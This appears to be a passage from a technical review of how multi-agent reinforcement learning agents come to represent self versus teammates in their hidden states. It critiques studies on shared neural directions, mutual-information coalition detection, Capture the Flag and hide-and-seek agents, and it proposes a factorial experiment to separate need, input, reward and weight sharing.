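Zhang and colleagues trained ten pairs of agents on a 10-by-10 grid. An explorer earned reward for visiting new tiles, and a chaser earned reward for both exploring and colliding with the explorer. Each agent had its own recurrent network of 256 units. The input gave the agent's own location in one set of 100 numbers and its partner's in another, which contained only zeros when the partner was outside a 7-by-7 field of view. The designers had therefore separated self from other in the input before training.

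For comparison, the researchers trained "non-social" pairs that earned no reward for collisions and didn't receive each other's locations. After training, the social pairs had significantly more shared directions than the non-social pairs. Non-social agents had almost none even when they could see their partner, so similar inputs alone don't explain the match. Shared directions also appeared in three other games, including one with image inputs and LSTM networks.

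Classifiers could decode from a social agent's hidden state whether a collision was happening and whether its partner was approaching or escaping. They failed on the non-social agents, but those agents hadn't received the partner's location, so their hidden states had little information about the partner to decode. An untrained network given the social agents' inputs would be a better control for measuring what training added.

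Part of the matching activity could come from the players being near each other. A chaser that follows an explorer stays on nearby tiles, so units that encode only an agent's own location would often vary together in the two networks. Proximity probably doesn't explain all of the match, because the partner's behaviour accounted for some of the activity in the strongest shared direction even after Zhang and colleagues controlled for the agent's own behaviour. This effect was stronger in chasers than in explorers, and chasers whose activity reflected more of the explorer's behaviour made more collisions.

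In the part of the mouse frontal cortex that the researchers recorded, the shared subspace reflected the behaviour of both the mouse and its partner, while the unique subspace mostly reflected the mouse's own behaviour. Because both subspaces contained information about the self, "shared" and "unique" shouldn't be read as "other" and "self".

### Removing the shared directions

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the shared directions affect behaviour. If the columns of $P$ are the chaser's ten strongest shared directions, they replaced its hidden state $h$ with

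$$h' = (I - PP^{\top})\,h$$

before computing each action. This removes all activity along those directions and leaves the rest unchanged. The edited chasers collided with the explorer less often, kept it in view for less of the time and stayed further away. Removing 25 random directions that carried about as much of the activity had no significant effect of this kind.

Most studies of game-playing agents lack a causal test like this one, which shows that chasers use these directions. But it doesn't show that the *match* between the networks matters. The researchers edited only the chaser, and the directions they removed probably contained information a chaser needs, such as where the explorer is. Losing that information would make the chaser worse at chasing whether or not any other network had matching activity.

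The example of P and Q shows the same thing on a small scale. Removing P's strongest shared direction turns both (1, 0) and (0, 1) into (0.5, 0.5). P's hidden state still shows that someone on its team has the flag, but not which player. P would play worse because it could no longer distinguish itself from its teammate, not because its activity had stopped matching Q's.

Another of Zhang and colleagues' results suggests that chasing doesn't require matching activity. They tested trained chasers against a partner that moved at random and so had no hidden state to match. The social chasers still collided with it more often and kept it in view for longer than the non-social chasers did. UCLA Health's *Study finds parallels between biological and artificial intelligence social behavior*, a summary from the researchers' university, overstates the removal experiment by describing it as direct evidence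 that synchronised patterns "causally drive social interactions".

Removing the same ten directions from chasers that face a random partner would distinguish between the two explanations. If collisions fell by as much as before, the directions would matter because of the information they carry. If collisions fell much less, the match with the explorer's network would be a more plausible cause of the original drop.

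### Finding coalitions from hidden states

Researchers can also use matching activity to group agents. Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026), in *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, measured the mutual information between agents' hidden states, which is how much knowing one state reduces uncertainty about the other. They define a coalition as a set of agents whose hidden states are more closely related to each other than to those of other agents.

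The method first estimates the mutual information $M_{ij}$ for every pair of agents, by comparing a sample of their hidden units over 150 episodes. It then looks for the division of the agents into two sets, $S$ and $T$, that separates as little mutual information as possible. To avoid cutting off a single agent, it minimises an approximation to

$$\frac{\text{cut}(S,T)}{\text{vol}(S)} + \frac{\text{cut}(S,T)}{\text{vol}(T)},$$

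where $\text{cut}(S,T)$ is the total mutual information between agents on opposite sides and $\text{vol}(S)$ adds up all the mutual information that involves members of $S$. Dividing each set again reveals smaller groups.

In the main experiment, twelve agents formed three groups of four, each made up of two pairs. An agent's reward depended on how many members of its group chose the same action, with a bonus if its partner did. The method cleanly separated one group from the other two in four of five training runs, and it identified all six pairs in every run. In another experiment, two agents swapped groups partway through training. Their rewards soon recovered, so their behaviour showed no lasting sign of the swap, but the method found the new groups in all five runs.

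The agents' inputs can explain these results. Every member of a group received the same "group target", one of four possible values, and both members of a pair also received the same "pair target". The agents had no memory and received no information about what the others did. An agent's hidden state depended only on its own weights and input, so two agents' states could be related only through the inputs they had in common. A target with four possible values carries at most two bits, which sets a limit on the true mutual information:

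| Two agents | Targets in common | Most mutual information possible |
|---|---|---|
| In the same pair | Group and pair | 4 bits |
| In the same group but different pairs | Group | 2 bits |
| In different groups | None | 0 bits |

Even untrained networks could show some of the hierarchy that the method found, because random weights also pass on information about the input. The agents also didn't need to use the targets, because a group whose members always chose the first action would earn the full reward. Exchanging two agents' groups would produce the new pattern in the same way if their targets changed along with their groups.

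Berg and colleagues' own control experiment shows how strong this effect can be. They trained twelve agents separately, giving each group of four a different fixed rule to copy. Given the same input, agents in a group chose the same action 98.4% of the time. The researchers then gave every agent a different random input and found almost no group structure in the hidden states. Mutual information was only 1.01 times as high within the sets that the method found as between them. When all the agents received the same input, the three groups appeared in the hidden states. The researchers regard these groups as spurious, yet the agents in the main experiment also had inputs in common.

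The researchers conclude that the method measures "genuine information-flow coupling", but they also acknowledge that mutual information can't distinguish interaction from common input. They recommend using the method to flag groups that need closer study. In their main experiment, the agents' hidden states were related even though the agents received no information about each other that they could represent. A stronger test would give the members of a group unrelated targets and let them watch each other's actions. Any mutual information between their hidden states would then have to come from observing each other.

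## What produces the separation

Shared inputs can make agents' hidden states match even if the agents never interact. Inputs can also separate self from other before an agent has learned anything. The more popular explanation is that agents need the separation to play well.

### The argument from need

The argument has three premises:

1. To do well at Capture the Flag, an agent must act differently when it holds the opponents' flag and when its teammate does, other things being equal.
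2. The network computes the probability of every action from its internal activity.
3. The trained agents do well.

It follows that the internal activity must differ between the two situations.

The second premise holds because these networks compute action probabilities from their activity, so different probabilities require different activity. Suppose an agent runs home on 90% of steps when it has the flag and on 10% when its teammate has it. Anyone with a copy of the network could take a recorded hidden state, sample an action from the probabilities it produces, and guess "the agent has the flag" whenever that action is to run home. These guesses would have a balanced accuracy of 90%, so the hidden state must contain enough information to tell who has the flag with at least that accuracy. A linear probe might do worse, because the network's later layers aren't linear.

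The first premise is easier to doubt. A player who has just picked up a flag is near the opponents' flag stand. An agent that always ran to that stand and then home would behave like a carrier after most pick-ups without encoding the flag at all. It would go wrong only in unusual cases, such as when its teammate got there first.

How much such mistakes cost determines how strongly training pushes against them. Let $p_{\text{self}}$ and $p_{\text{mate}}$ be the shares of steps on which each player holds the flag, and let $G_{\text{self}}$ and $G_{\text{mate}}$ be what the agent gains per step by choosing the right action for that situation instead of the other one. An agent that can't distinguish the situations has to treat them alike, and loses at least

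$$\min(p_{\text{self}}\,G_{\text{self}},\; p_{\text{mate}}\,G_{\text{mate}}).$$

If the agent holds the flag on 20% of steps, its teammate holds it on 1%, and the right action is worth one point in both cases, an agent that acts wrongly only when its teammate has the flag loses just 0.01 points per step. Training might never correct that mistake.

Even if all three premises hold, the argument doesn't establish where the difference is. In the FTW agent, the difference has to reach the random vector $z_t$, from which the network computes its actions, but before that it could be in either LSTM, in the external memory or only in the current picture. The argument also doesn't establish which code carries the difference, since network A, with its separate units, and network B, with its largely shared code, are both consistent with it. Nor does it establish whether the agent learned the difference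 or received it in its input. The Columbia group's idea that a moderate handicap improves a hider's representations is a version of the same argument and leaves the same questions open.

### One reward for a whole team

OpenAI's hide-and-seek seems to give agents little reason to represent themselves separately from their teammates, because the team reward at each step depends only on whether any hider is seen.

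The value function needs a little more, because it forecasts later rewards too. A hider one step from a wall will soon be out of sight, while one in the middle of an empty room may not be. But the value function doesn't need to know whether the exposed hider is the agent itself. If teammates P and Q always receive the same rewards, then

$$V_P(s) = V_Q(s)$$

in every state $s$ of the game. There may be one exception. Baker and colleagues also gave agents a penalty of −10 for going too far outside the play area. If only the agent that strays pays this penalty, its value function has a reason to identify it.

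The policy, however, works best for the team when each hider can tell whether it is the exposed one. Suppose a seeker sees hider P but not hider Q, P can get behind a wall in one step, and Q has a 30% chance of exposing itself if it moves. If P runs and Q stays put, the team receives +1. If both know only that somebody is seen and both run, the average reward is 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4. If both stay put, the reward is −1.

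Training can teach this even though the reward doesn't identify anyone. The training algorithm compares the return after an action with the value function's prediction. In this example, running leads to more reward than predicted for P and less for Q, so the same team reward encourages exposed hiders to run and discourages hidden ones from running. The signal is noisy, because P may run for cover just as a seeker spots Q. A value function that is given the full game state can account for some of this noise. When Baker and colleagues restricted it to what the agent could see, training with the same computing budget never got past the stage where seekers use ramps.

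The hide-and-seek agents use separate networks for the policy and the value function, so only training the policy shapes the policy's hidden state. In Capture the Flag, both functions read $z_t$, and training either one can shape the layers before it. If agents represent themselves and their teammates separately because choosing actions requires it, probes of the hide-and-seek policy should distinguish "I am seen" from "my teammate is seen" better than probes of the value network do, when each network is compared with an untrained copy of itself.

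### Success without tracking anyone

Agents can sometimes cooperate well without using any information about each other. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with a simple Prediction Game in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*. At every step, four agents each choose an action and predict the others' choices. Each agent observes only its two neighbours' previous actions, and all four share a reward for accurate predictions.

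The researchers also trained "blind" agents, which received no observations, not even of their own past actions. These agents scored almost as well as the others. After training, the researchers replaced two of the four agents with scripted ones.

| Type of agent | Score with the agents it trained with | Score with two scripted agents |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| No memory | 9.59 | 4.04 |
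| Recurrent, blind | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| No memory, blind | 9.23 | 4.62 |

The agents had settled on conventions. If one agent almost always chooses the same action, the others can learn to predict that action without watching. Tessera and colleagues estimated that the agents' actions shared little information with either their observations or their hidden states. What a blind agent has learned about its partners is in its weights. Its hidden state can't show what a partner has just done, because that information never enters the network.

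The first premise of the argument from need fails here, since the best action doesn't depend on anything that varies during play. Tessera and colleagues then restored the need by training new agents with two scripted partners. Each partner repeated an action for a fixed number of steps before moving on to the next, and every episode started at a random point in this cycle. The recurrent agents learned to predict these partners, agents without memory did worse, and blind agents failed. Actions shared more information with both observations and hidden states than before. The network designs hadn't changed, so this is good evidence that need affects what agents use. But they measured how actions depend on observations and memory, not whether the network has separate codes for different players.

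Such conventions are harder to form in Capture the Flag because the maps are random and agents can't agree in advance on who will have the flag at a given time. Fixed roles are still possible. If one agent always attacked and its teammate always defended, the defender would seldom need to represent itself as a flag carrier. Fixed roles are risky for FTW agents, which play with changing teammates from a population, but less so for a self-play agent, which always plays with copies of itself.

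A simple way to test whether agents need certain information in a game is to train them without it. In MABrax, where several agents each control part of a robot's body, Tessera and colleagues found that blind agents could still do fairly well on some tasks. In SMAX, a simplified version of StarCraft battles, recurrent agents did much better than memoryless ones, yet their actions shared only about 22% of the maximum possible information with their observations and about 33% with their hidden states. For Capture the Flag, a researcher could train agents that can't see their teammates. If they won as often as normal agents, the teammate's status would be of little use, even if a probe could read it well.

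*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* varied the need to model a partner in another way, by changing whether agents could assign their partner's jobs. As described earlier, probes recovered less about a partner's speeds from the agents that couldn't. This is the most direct evidence that need affects what a hidden state contains, but the change may also have affected the agents' inputs, because an agent that can assign jobs can try its partner at both jobs and watch the results.

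The same study trained blind cooks with partners that ranged from competent to mostly random. The cooks knew their own position and orientation and what they were holding, but could not see their partner. With new partners, they made an average of 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for blind agents trained with only one partner and 1.08 for blind agents without memory. The paper describes this as partner modelling, but a blind cook could adapt by remembering that the pot is filling slowly, which is a fact about the kitchen. An agent can therefore respond to another player's abilities even if nothing in its hidden state is specifically about that player.

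### What the inputs hand over

A first-person camera determines which player is "self" before training begins. In Capture the Flag, the network also receives the agent's own flag status, shown on its display, through different pixels from those showing a teammate carrying a flag.

This alone can make the codes look separate. Suppose two unrelated patterns of pixels feed into an untrained layer of 256 units with random weights. Each pattern changes the layer's activity in a random direction, and the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically about

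$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{256}} \approx 0.06,$$

which puts them within about four degrees of a right angle. An untrained network could therefore pass a test for separate codes. Researchers who measure the angle between $u_{\text{self}}$ and $u_{\text{mate}}$ should compare it with the angle in an untrained copy, just as they do for probe scores. For an agent with a first-person camera, a shared code may be the more impressive finding, because training would have had to bring the two directions together.

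The hide-and-seek network separates self from other in its architecture. It keeps a vector $x_{\text{self}}$ for the agent's own position, velocity and range-sensor readings. It also computes a vector $e_j$ for each of the $n$ other players and objects in view, and uses an attention mechanism to let these vectors influence each other. It then averages them and computes the input to the LSTM from

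$$\Big[\,x_{\text{self}},\; \tfrac{1}{n}\textstyle\sum_j e_j\,\Big].$$

The network keeps the agent's own information in a reserved place and averages the other players' information with that of the boxes and ramps. If the vectors $e_j$ contained only positions, teammates 2 and 8 metres away would produce the same average as teammates 4 and 6 metres away. Training can avoid this by making the vectors more complicated, but it starts with a more precise description of the agent than of the others. The network also uses the same weights to process all the other players, whichever team they are on. We should therefore expect an untrained copy of this network to separate the agent from everyone else more sharply than it separates teammates from opponents.

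The reserved place identifies the agent's own body, but the network still has to infer whether a seeker can see it. The Capture the Flag display also shows the agent's status directly. An input can therefore provide the agent's identity, its status, or both.

In some games, the input labels the player that the network is controlling. *Agent-Centric Representations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Shang, Espeholt and colleagues, 2021) trained teams on a simulated football game in which every player receives an overhead map of the whole pitch. The map has separate layers for the home team, the opponents, the ball and the player currently being controlled. In another game, Cleanup, each agent sees itself in blue and all the others in red. The players share one network, so without these labels they would all receive the same input and have the same action probabilities.

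With an overhead map, unlike a first-person camera, the network starts out representing its own player and its teammates in nearly the same way. The same image filters process every player on the home team, so a pattern such as "a player is near the ball" will look similar whoever the player is. To tell its own player apart from its teammates, the network has to combine that pattern with the label.

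Shang and colleagues also compared two side tasks. In one, each agent predicted its own next position. In the other, it predicted which positions any players would occupy, without identifying which player would be where. Agents given the first task did better against the game's built-in opponents. This might mean that representing oneself separately helps, but predicting all the players at once is also harder. The researchers suggest that it can overwhelm the main training. They compared scores and did not look for separate codes in the agents' hidden states.

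The timing of inputs also matters. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) studied agents with recurrent memory that exchange messages. Each agent sees its own state, one of three possible values, only at the first step. A linear probe read this state from memory with 100% accuracy at all ten steps. For the other agent's state, accuracy started at chance (33%) and rose to 99.9% after two rounds of messages. The setup is close to the hidden-display test suggested for Capture the Flag, and the results show that a trained agent can remember a fact about itself after the fact disappears from its input. They also show how facts about the self can become decodable before facts about others because they arrive first. An untrained recurrent network might also retain some of the first observation, so training may not fully explain the agent's memory of itself.

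### Agents that have to find themselves

The effect of a label is clearest in tasks without one. In *Self-orienting in human and machine learning* (2023), De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues created simple video games in which players had to work out which of several figures they controlled to do well. The researchers define a minimal self as a representation of one's body at a particular time and place, together with the recognition that this body is the one taking the actions.

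A player can solve such a problem by comparing key presses with movements. Suppose there are four figures, one of which obeys the player while the others move at random in four directions. Each of the others has a one in four chance of matching the first key press, but only a one in 64 chance of matching three in a row, so a few presses are usually enough to identify the player's figure. A network can learn the same method if it stores its recent actions and how each figure moved.

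The 124 human players were close to optimal at finding themselves. Well-known deep reinforcement learning algorithms were far from optimal, though they can master much more complex games. These agents needed to identify themselves at least as much as a Capture the Flag agent does, so need alone doesn't guarantee that training will produce a good solution. The argument from need applies only to agents that already play well, and an input that identifies the agent may be part of the reason they play well.

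Other kinds of training can make up for a missing label. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*, trained a robot without identity labels to pick itself out by matching what it senses of its own joints with what it sees. It could identify itself among people and even among robots with identical bodies. Its joint sensors still gave it private information about its own body, much as a player's own key presses do.

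### Rewards that name a player

Rewards in Capture the Flag often depend on who does something. Of the 13 events that can earn or cost points, three come in matching versions for the agent and its teammate. The table lists these and the two events in which the agent tags an opponent.

| Event | Default points if the agent does it | Default points if its teammate does | How FTW's evolved weight changed |
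|---|---|---|---|
| Captures the flag | 6 | 5 | Not published |
| Picks up the opponents' flag | 1 | 0 | Large early in training, smaller later |
| Returns its own team's flag | 1 | 0 | Not published |
| Tags an opponent who has the flag | 2 | No such event | Doubled for one of the two tagging events |
| Tags an opponent who doesn't | 1 | No such event | See above |

The other five events are being tagged with the flag, being tagged without it, and the opponents capturing, picking up or returning a flag. All five are worth zero by default. FTW's evolved penalty for the opponents capturing a flag doubled during training.

 

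A reward that depends on who carries the flag favors a value function that separates the players, but only weakly under the default points. Suppose a flag is 75 steps from home and certain to get there. With the discount of 0.99, the capture is worth 2.82 points now if the agent has the flag and 2.35 if its teammate does. A value function that treated the two cases alike could estimate 2.59 for both and be off by only 0.24. Its estimates would be much further off if they didn't depend on whether anyone had the flag.

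These points don't favour one code over another either. A value function can output 6 for the agent and 5 for its teammate from either network, by giving the two units weights of 6 and 5 in network A or 2.5 and 1 in network B.

Instead of the default points, Jaderberg and colleagues gave each FTW agent random initial weights between 0.1 and 10 in size, positive for good events and negative for bad ones. The agent's own captures and its teammate's had the same range, so the starting rewards did not systematically favour the agent's own achievements. Training then kept weights that helped the team win. Jaderberg and colleagues charted the evolved weights of only three events, in relative terms, and none of them is an action by the teammate. We therefore don't know whether the evolved rewards distinguished the two players more or less sharply than the default points did.

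The FTW agent receives its previous reward as an input, so rewards can also give it information. If changing the rewards changed the hidden state, the cause might be a new incentive to separate the players or just new evidence about who did what.

### Four selective neurons against two

Jaderberg and colleagues found four highly selective neurons in the FTW agent and two in the agent trained by self-play on the default points. This comparison can't isolate the effect of any one of FTW's innovations, because the two agents differ in several ways at once. The comparison of their probe scores has the same problem. These differences accumulate across the intermediate agents.

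| Agent | Trained in a population | Evolved rewards | Two LSTMs at different speeds | Flags per match without opponents | Selective neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, default points | No | No | No | 9 | 2 |
| Population, default points | Yes | No | No | 14 | Not reported |
| FTW with one LSTM | Yes | Yes | No | 23 | Not reported |
| FTW | Yes | Yes | Yes | 37 | 4 |

Each addition improved the score, but identifying which additions produced the extra neurons would require neuron counts for the two middle agents. Population training itself combines several changes, since it gives an agent more varied teammates and opponents and also adjusts settings such as the learning rate.

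The agents' style of play could also affect the number of selective neurons. To count as selective, a neuron has to classify more than 97% of steps correctly. Suppose a neuron is active on 90% of the steps when an opponent has the flag and silent on 99% of the others. Its accuracy is 98.1% if opponents hold the flag 10% of the time, but drops to 96.3%, below the threshold, if they hold it 30% of the time. A weaker agent that lets its opponents keep the flag for longer could therefore have fewer selective neurons even if its neurons distinguished these steps just as reliably.

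The comparison also involves very few neurons, and the published counts don't include repeated training runs. Even a reliable difference would be in how many facts have their own neuron, and wouldn't show whether the agent uses different codes for itself and its teammate.

### One network for several players

Self-play and population training also differ in whether players share weights. All four players in a self-play match use the same weights, while each player in an FTW training match has its own network.

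Sharing weights can increase the need to watch other players. Suppose three agents have to cover three landmarks, and all three run the same network on the same map with no label to tell them apart. They then have the same action probabilities, so if they choose independently, they will cover all three landmarks at most 22% of the time (6 in 27). To do better, they need inputs that differ, such as each agent's own position. A player number would also work, since player 1 could always take the first landmark, player 2 the second and player 3 the third. Agents could then follow that convention and ignore each other, whereas an egocentric view encourages them to respond to where everyone is.

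Sharing weights also broadens a network's experience. A network that plays every position learns what to do both as a carrier and as a carrier's teammate. With separate networks, an agent that always defends may get little practice carrying a flag, so it may continue to represent "I have the flag" poorly. The Prediction Game agents had separate weights, so it is still unclear how often agents with shared weights develop similar conventions.

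In *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, Cao warns that a partner's goal might be decodable only because both agents have the same weights. But shared weights can't by themselves reveal a goal that changes from one episode to the next. The probe's accuracy in that experiment started at chance, so the information it later decoded must have come from what happened during the episode. A more serious worry is that a network trained only with copies of itself may recognise a goal only when its partner pursues it exactly as the network would. Testing the probe with partners from separate training runs would show whether the network has this limitation.

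Baker and colleagues trained hide-and-seek agents with shared weights and with separate weights. The agents with separate weights needed more training but still reached all six stages of strategy, so sharing is not necessary for the behaviour. It is unknown whether sharing affects how the agents represent themselves and other players, because nobody seems to have compared the hidden states of the two kinds of agent.

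### An experiment to separate the causes

A factorial experiment, which tries every combination of several changes, could separate these causes. A small grid version of Capture the Flag with two players a side would be enough. The researcher would vary four things:

- **Need.** In one version, the carrier has to run home while its teammate holds down a switch elsewhere. In the other, both players have to run home whoever has the flag, so the agent only needs to know that its team has it.
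- **Input.** In one version, the agent's display shows throughout whether it has the flag. In the other, a brief signal shows who has picked up the flag, in the same form for both players, and then disappears.
- **Reward.** Either the carrier earns more than its teammate for a capture, or both earn the same.
- **Weights.** The two teammates either share a network or have separate ones.

This gives 16 combinations. With ten training runs of each, the researcher would train 160 sets of agents. If each run took 10 million steps, as in the Prediction Game, the total would be 1.6 billion steps, less than the two billion that a single FTW agent played.

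Some conditions would have to stay the same throughout. All agents would have the same memory and an egocentric view, and none would receive its previous reward as an input. The policy and value function would share a recurrent layer, so that rewards could influence the hidden state through both. Scripted teammates with varied habits would join some matches to discourage conventions. The researcher would show every network the same recorded games, with the display adjusted for each version, so that differences in play would not affect the results.

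For each network, the researcher would measure how well probes identify the carrier and the angle between $u_{\text{self}}$ and $u_{\text{mate}}$, and compare both with an untrained copy. Swapping hidden states between matched games in which different players have the flag would then test whether the agent uses the difference. The causes predict different results:

| If this matters | Expected result |
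|---|---|
| Need | Training improves identification of the carrier mainly in the switch version, and swapping hidden states there changes which player runs home |
| Input | With the constant display, the codes are already far apart in untrained networks, and training adds little |
| Reward | Agents identify the carrier even when both should run home, but swapping hidden states mostly changes the value estimate |
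| Shared weights | Agents encode both players' statuses about equally well, while agents with separate weights encode best the role they usually play |

None of the first three predicts whether a trained network will end up with a separate code or a shared one that also marks the carrier. The angles would show that separately. A further version could test how much depends on telling the agent which player it is, by replacing the egocentric view with an overhead map on which the agent has to find itself.

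Testing the combinations is important because one cause can hide another. Suppose the average angle between the codes is 30 degrees with neither the need nor the display, 80 degrees with either one alone, and 85 degrees with both. A researcher who started with both and removed only the need or only the display would see the angle fall by just 5 degrees, and might conclude that neither matters much, even though either one is enough to produce most of the separation. Capture the Flag agents have both, so removing only one from their game could mislead researchers in this way.
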